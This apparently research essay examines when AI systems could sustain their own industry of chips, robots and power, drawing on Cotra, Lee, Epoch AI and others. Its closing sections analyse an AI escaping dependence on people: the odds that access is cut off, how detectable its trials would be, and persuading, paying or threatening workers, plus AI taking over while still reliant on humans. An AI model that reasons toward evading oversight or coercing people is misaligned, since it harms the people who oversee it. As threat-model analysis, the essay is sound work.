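How much equipment an AI system would need at the start depends on when people stop supplying it. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers the extreme case in which every human suddenly dies, and calls AI *self-sufficient* if the AI systems could then keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely. This is capability closure with AI running the machines. The AI systems would have the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots that can build and maintain that industry.

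At first such a population could grow by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. It would still have to maintain its power plants, buildings and robots, and eventually it would have to mine quartz, make chips and build new data centers. Over longer periods it would run short of particular materials and have to find substitutes.

Cotra separates having the necessary skills from using them. Suppose an AI could build and maintain power plants through robots, but people still do this work. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build enough robots before the grid failed. Cotra would not count it as self-sufficient, because it would lack the equipment to use its skills.

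Cotra expects this gap to be short. Once AI can do all the work of producing AI, she thinks AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers will race to automate, and obstacles such as regulation will delay them by a couple of years at most. That is plausible for AI companies, which already automate as much of their own research as they can, but less obvious for mines and electric utilities. Cotra suggests, though, that AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers.

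### Counting the people AI still needs

Full self-sufficiency is a late milestone, so Cotra also proposes weaker ones based on how many people an AI population needs and how skilled those people must be. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production, record what people and robots do at each step, and track how the number of people changes.

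An AI that knows how to run a chip plant could direct untrained people through cameras and earpieces. In their debate, Cotra and Lee agreed that this could become possible long before robots can do everything, and Lee put the gap at a decade or more. Cotra thought millions of robots might need only thousands of human helpers, but Lee thought they would need far more.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three more milestones by what would happen if people stopped working in a particular industry. At *adequacy*, the machines could still produce something without people, however slowly. Farming hasn't reached this point, because tractors can't grow food on their own. At *parity*, losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner no longer helps a computer.

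Machines can be adequate at making AI hardware without being self-sufficient. If machines working alone made 100 chips a year while 1,000 wore out, they would be adequate by this definition, but the AI population would shrink. To be self-sufficient, they have to make chips, robots and power equipment faster than these wear out.

Cotra also expects a period when nobody can tell whether AI is self-sufficient. Robots would do most of the work and people would do odd jobs, but it would be unclear how hard the remaining workers would be to replace.

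### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Cotra's forecast relies on companies automating physical and software work at the same time, and on AI becoming much more intelligent. She expects automated AI research to produce systems that can learn a new skill from far less data than current systems need. Those systems could learn mining, electrical engineering and chip-making, and the remaining task would mostly be to manufacture enough robots for them to operate.

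Lee bases his forecast on his reporting about robots that spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he tried a Starship sidewalk delivery robot and thought such robots would soon be everywhere. They needed no major hardware breakthrough, and the company grew a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee expects that even after somebody builds a humanoid with all the necessary abilities, it will take 10 to 20 years to make 100 million to a billion that are cheap and easy to repair. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job with specialized machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is usually cheaper than buying a humanoid.

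Starship is an imperfect comparison because Lee himself thinks thin profits held it back, whereas more chip plants would be very profitable. But Cotra's forecast depends on better AI research leading quickly to skill at physical work, which nobody has observed. To settle the matter, both would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easy they are to repair.

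### The argument from closure

Neither Cotra nor Lee started from a calculation of seed size. But the theory of closure suggests how an AI with intellectual skills and no factories or robots could end up with a complete industry. The argument has five premises:

1. AI can supply all the design and control that industry needs.
2. Existing machines under AI control can make the machines that are missing.
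3. The resulting set of machines closes.
4. It closes before equipment that it can't yet replace wears out.
5. The AI has access to materials, power and machines throughout.

The premises affect one another, so it would be a mistake to estimate a probability for each and multiply them. For example, if people keep selling chips to the AI, it has no deadline for learning to make them.

### Design and control

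The evidence that AI can do the intellectual work is strongest in software. In her later post, Cotra thought AI was very close to adequacy in AI research, since coding agents could already work for long periods and instruct other agents. But she also thought a large team of agents working without people would probably get stuck within weeks.

Running an industry is messier work than coding. In January 2026, Cotra gave managing a profitable vending machine as an example of something that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, couldn't do. By July, AI managers were dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork at a real cafe and a real shop, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). This work is closer to managing a factory than any written test is, but the episode counts the gap between clean and messy work among the biggest unresolved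 questions in AI forecasting.

Physical jobs that take hours are another difficulty. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* (2026) reports that the latest robot model from Physical Intelligence can remember at most 15 minutes of what it has done. One robotics executive expects general-purpose AI to plan the long jobs and leave the short tasks to robot models. According to the article, this division probably won't always work, because people often learn something during a small task that makes them change the whole plan.

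Design is harder to assess because almost nobody has estimated how long it would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes choosing a specific technology, specifying the number and ability of the AI workers, and calculating how long they would need to develop it. Epoch AI found only one public example, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system. Nobody has done the same for a simplified chip plant, which would be a more useful test of whether AI could design a closed industry. Even a sound design might be little help in predicting when the technology would be built. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for spaceflight, 41 years before a rocket reached space.

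### People directed by AI

An AI without a body could start with people, robots in existing factories, or a compact seed that somebody had built for it.

Human workers and all the world's existing machines are available immediately. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could increase physical output about tenfold before robots replace anyone. They expect advice from AI to make individual workers about twice as productive and better management to make firms about three times as productive. Office workers who move into manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which they round down to 10.

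That figure is probably too high to reach quickly. The most productive firms may owe some of their advantage to better equipment or richer customers, which advice can't supply, and twice as many manual workers would need more tools. But AI-directed workers don't have to raise output tenfold to make robots, because they only have to make the machines that an automated industry lacks, and existing factories already make most kinds of machine.

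An industry that runs on human labor isn't self-sufficient, however well AI directs it.

### Robots in existing factories

General-purpose robots could take over from people without anyone having to redesign every factory, but companies would first have to make enough of them. In a report for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They warn against extending this trend, because most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Production of robot arms, a much older business, was about 570,000 and doubling only every eight years.

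The tightest limit on humanoid robot production comes from precision gears called reducers. A motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer trades speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, of which the world makes about three million a year, and four cycloidal reducers, of which it makes about two million. Either supply is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number made in 2025, and only if nobody else buys any of these gears.

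This limit can rise, because reducers need accuracy to micrometers, rather than the nanometers chips need, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think that if demand for useful robots surged at the end of 2027, production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million would be plausible, and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building a factory takes six to nine months in China when everything goes quickly, and two years or more in most Western countries.

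These numbers have to be compared with how long robots last. If production stays constant, the largest fleet it can maintain is

fleet = robots made per year × years each robot lasts

If each robot lasts five years, building 500,000 a year can maintain a fleet of 2.5 million, and building 10 million a year can maintain 50 million. Maintaining Lee's lower figure of 100 million would take 20 million new robots a year, or 100 million a year if each lasted only one year. Doubling a robot's working life therefore increases the fleet that can be maintained as much as doubling the number of robot factories.

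Denain and Rivière assumed that ordinary engineers and workers would run the expansion, and mostly set aside robots building robots. Both choices make their estimates low for an industry directed by AI. But robots can speed up production only once there are many capable ones, so these limits still apply to the early years.

### Robot hands or robot control

People disagree about why humanoid robots aren't more useful. Cotra thinks the main problem is control, while Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. If Cotra is right, better AI could make existing robots useful very quickly, but if the problem is the hands, somebody has to design and manufacture better ones first.

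In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Most robot hands still consist of two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the 1960s. Brooks also argues that companies are training robots with the wrong data, because they use videos of people at work, which don't record what the fingers feel. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but his objection about touch doesn't depend on that.

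If a person can do a job by operating a robot remotely, the robot's body is good enough for that job, but it lacks the software to do the job on its own. At an event in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI concludes that their hardware was good enough for bartending but their software wasn't.

Serving drinks is a fairly easy test, though. Brooks quotes another roboticist, Benjie Holson, who points out that remote operators get no good information about force and can do little more with a robot's fingers than open and close them. Holson guesses that current methods are accurate to one to three centimeters, which is enough for folding towels but not for repairing a machine tool.

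Results for particular tasks suggest that control is the more common problem. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that robots could pick varied items in warehouses with more than 99 percent reliability, but that few could handle a task or an object they hadn't trained on. It found no attempts to have a robot connect the cables inside a computer case. But the battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99 percent reliability, so at least some robot hands can do delicate work when the task is always the same.

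Robots have also improved at learning new tasks. Holson set 15 household challenges in September 2025, and within four months Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them. Its robots succeeded only 52 percent of the time and mostly took four to ten times as long as a person. They also needed a lot of training for each task, including 176 successful examples of turning a sock inside out. In August 2026 another company, Generalist, said its latest model could do a new task after a single demonstration. If that holds for factory work, the control problem may quickly become easier.

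The robots would also need to be durable, and better control solves only part of that problem. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for five to 15 minutes and then has to cool down for ten. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids fell over when they crouched because thousands of steps had bent a circuit board until a cable came loose. Technicians fix such faults in an ordinary factory, but a self-sufficient system would need robots that could find and repair them in one another.

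Hardware also affects how fast a robot can learn. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) quotes Sangbae Kim, an engineer at MIT, who says that learning by trial and error solved much of the problem of walking, but "the hardware was the enabler". Robots with conventional motors broke whenever they made a mistake, but Kim's motors have some give, so a robot can fail without breaking and learn from the failure.

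A planner could also reduce the need for dexterous robots by changing the factory. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if the machines around them had bigger knobs. Simpler hands would save work on the robots, but somebody would have to rebuild those machines.

### A compact seed

A seed designed for robots from the start could avoid tools designed for people. It could also be very light. The NASA team proposed 100 tons, Metzger and colleagues 7.7 tons, and Feynman about 50 kilograms for his Autofac.

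None of these three designs would let an AI start with nothing, and nobody has built any of them. The two smaller ones import their electronics for years, and the Autofac's weight doesn't include the data center that runs its AI. An AI without machines would first have to get existing factories to make a compact seed, either by directing people or by operating robots. The seed could then be useful for expanding in a remote place, but it wouldn't replace the larger industry that made it.

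### Whether the machines would close

Existing industry already closes when people do part of the work. For an AI, the question is whether it still closes without them.

Lee's examples are jobs in awkward places, such as logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and crawling through narrow spaces to connect cables. As with the mine in Chile, a person would have to be nearby to do whatever a robot couldn't. The general-purpose robots that Cotra expects would answer this objection only if they could also reach all these places and keep working there.

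A simpler industry would leave fewer of these jobs. One participant in an online discussion argued that chip-making is so complicated because manufacturers have optimized it for cost. An AI could instead draw circuits with electron beams, using machines that are much easier to build than the most advanced lithography machines. Each would be very slow, so the AI might need millions of them. The industry would have to make fewer difficult machines, but it would need more equipment overall before it could replace its chips. Nobody has worked out whether this trade-off is worthwhile.

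*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to survive on its own. It suggests that complete self-sufficiency could take more than a century at current levels of technology, but much less with human help. This is weak evidence about timing, because Yamakawa got the difficulty ratings by asking language models. The list also can't serve as a parts list, because only ten items concern hardware, energy or materials, and one of those is self-replication itself.

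### How far an industry can grow on its original chips

Suppose deliveries of chips stop, but the AI still has machines, materials and power. It then has to build a chip industry before too many of its chips fail. If chips last L years and the industry doubles every D years, it can grow by a factor of

2^(L/D)

If chips last six years and the industry doubles every year, it can grow by a factor of 2⁶, or 64, before its chips wear out. A 10,000-ton industry could reach 640,000 tons in that time. If the smallest closed industry weighed a million tons, the starting industry would have to weigh at least a million divided by 64, or about 15,600 tons.

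Slower growth changes the answer enormously:

| Chip life | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years | Doubling every six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4-fold | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3 years | 8-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 years | 64-fold | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 10 years | 1,024-fold | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |

Davidson and Hadshar expect automated industry with present technology to double roughly every year. They note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years, while the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. If chips lasted six years, the million-ton industry would need a starting weight of 125,000 tons with a two-year doubling time, and 500,000 tons, half the weight of the closed industry, with a six-year doubling time.

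Any delay also uses up chip life. If the chips last six years and a chip plant takes two years to build and get working, the industry has only four years to grow large enough to start building it. At one doubling a year, it could grow 16-fold in that time, instead of 64-fold in the full six years. Relearning unwritten skills would leave even less time for growth.

The calculation also ignores the chips that new machines need. If the industry grows 64-fold without new chips, each original chip has to control 64 times as much equipment. The AI would need a large stock of spare chips, machines that need very little control, or much more efficient software. Without any of these, a chip shortage could stop growth long before the chips wore out.

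### How long chips last

Estimates of chip life range from one year to ten. At the short end, the Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* reports a claim that AI chips in heavily used data centers last one or two years, or three at most. The claim comes from an unnamed person, supposedly a senior specialist at Google's parent company, whose identity the outlet couldn't verify. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from the Princeton research center CITP, also gives one to three years, but that figure combines physical wear with the time until better chips make the old ones uncompetitive.

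Much of the public argument is about accounting. According to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation*, the three largest cloud companies had all settled on six-year lifetimes by 2023. The investor Michael Burry estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation on their equipment by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025).

An isolated AI couldn't buy newer chips, so it would have no reason to scrap old ones that still worked, and only physical failure matters for the growth calculation. *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025) includes an estimate that AI chips physically last five to ten years but are worth running for only three to five. Goedecke collects other evidence that chips last, including Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips in full use and a statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server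 with Nvidia's A100 chips. But these companies benefit from the belief that chips last, and a server can stay in service while technicians replace its parts.

Chips also don't all fail at the same time. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent. If that rate stayed constant and nobody could repair the failed chips, 57 percent would still work after six years and 15 percent after 20. Goedecke mentions an academic group that reported losing less than 20 percent of its chips in six years. An AI could probably make its chips last longer by running them cooler and less intensively, but it would have less computing power.

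Six years is therefore a reasonable planning figure, but the AI would lose computing power gradually. If it could manage with a tenth of the original amount, it might have decades.

The power grid could fail much sooner. In another exchange in the same online discussion, one participant imagined an AI as intelligent as von Neumann, left alone on Earth with one chip, a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. It would salvage more chips and panels and build more robots from scrap. A critic replied that the grid would collapse within days. When the first participant pointed out that a solar panel doesn't need the grid, the critic agreed that such an AI could rebuild industry, though slowly and painfully.

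The toolkit in this story can be tiny because the AI could salvage everything that people had manufactured, including chips that it couldn't make for a long time. The story also assumes that a very capable AI fits on one chip, which the critic doubted, and that its two robots can repair each other. An AI that needs a large data center would have to keep a much larger power supply running from the first day.

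### Access as the smallest seed

An AI that can trade doesn't have to wait for abandoned equipment, because it starts inside an economy that already makes chips, robots and power plants. If it can earn money and find people willing to sell to it, it can order a machine instead of making one. Its smallest starting toolkit may then be access to that economy, with no machinery of its own.

An AI that rents more computers and copies its software onto them has multiplied, but its surroundings supply nearly all the capability this takes, as they did for the robot that only had to insert a fuse. The AI can't make the computers, and the people who can make them could stop.

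Those people can refuse to sell, cut off the power or take back control of the machines. The AI needs them not to do so until its industry can make everything it needs, which could take a long time. If there were a 10 percent chance each year that people would withdraw something essential, the AI would have a 35 percent chance of keeping its access for ten years and a 12 percent chance of keeping it for 20. In reality, people would be more likely to withdraw access if they noticed something alarming and could bear the loss.

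AI Impacts thinks people would have a good chance of noticing an AI testing its skills on chip plants and power grids, because this would be much easier to detect than deception about its aims. The AI could instead persuade or force people with the necessary skills to cooperate, but this would be harder than winning over a small group because those people are spread across the world.

This argument is weaker if people do the automating themselves. Cotra expects companies to automate chip plants and power stations because it's profitable, so the trials would happen openly and with the owners' approval. People could see a plant running without workers and still see no reason to withdraw anything.

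Yamakawa points out that people can bargain with AI as long as it depends on their physical abilities, and that they might delay its self-sufficiency to keep this advantage. He also warns that this delay could entrench a conflict with AI systems that are meant to maintain themselves. People could lose the advantage without deciding to give it up, because they may come to depend on AI as well. If AI ran the hospitals, farms and armies, cutting off its supply of chips would hurt the people who did it. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while they still needed people for important physical work.

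An AI system that needs tens of millions of workers in many countries can easily replace any one of them, but it can't easily control them all. If it needs only a few hundred, each may be able to stop something essential, but the system or its human allies would have far fewer people to pay, persuade or threaten.
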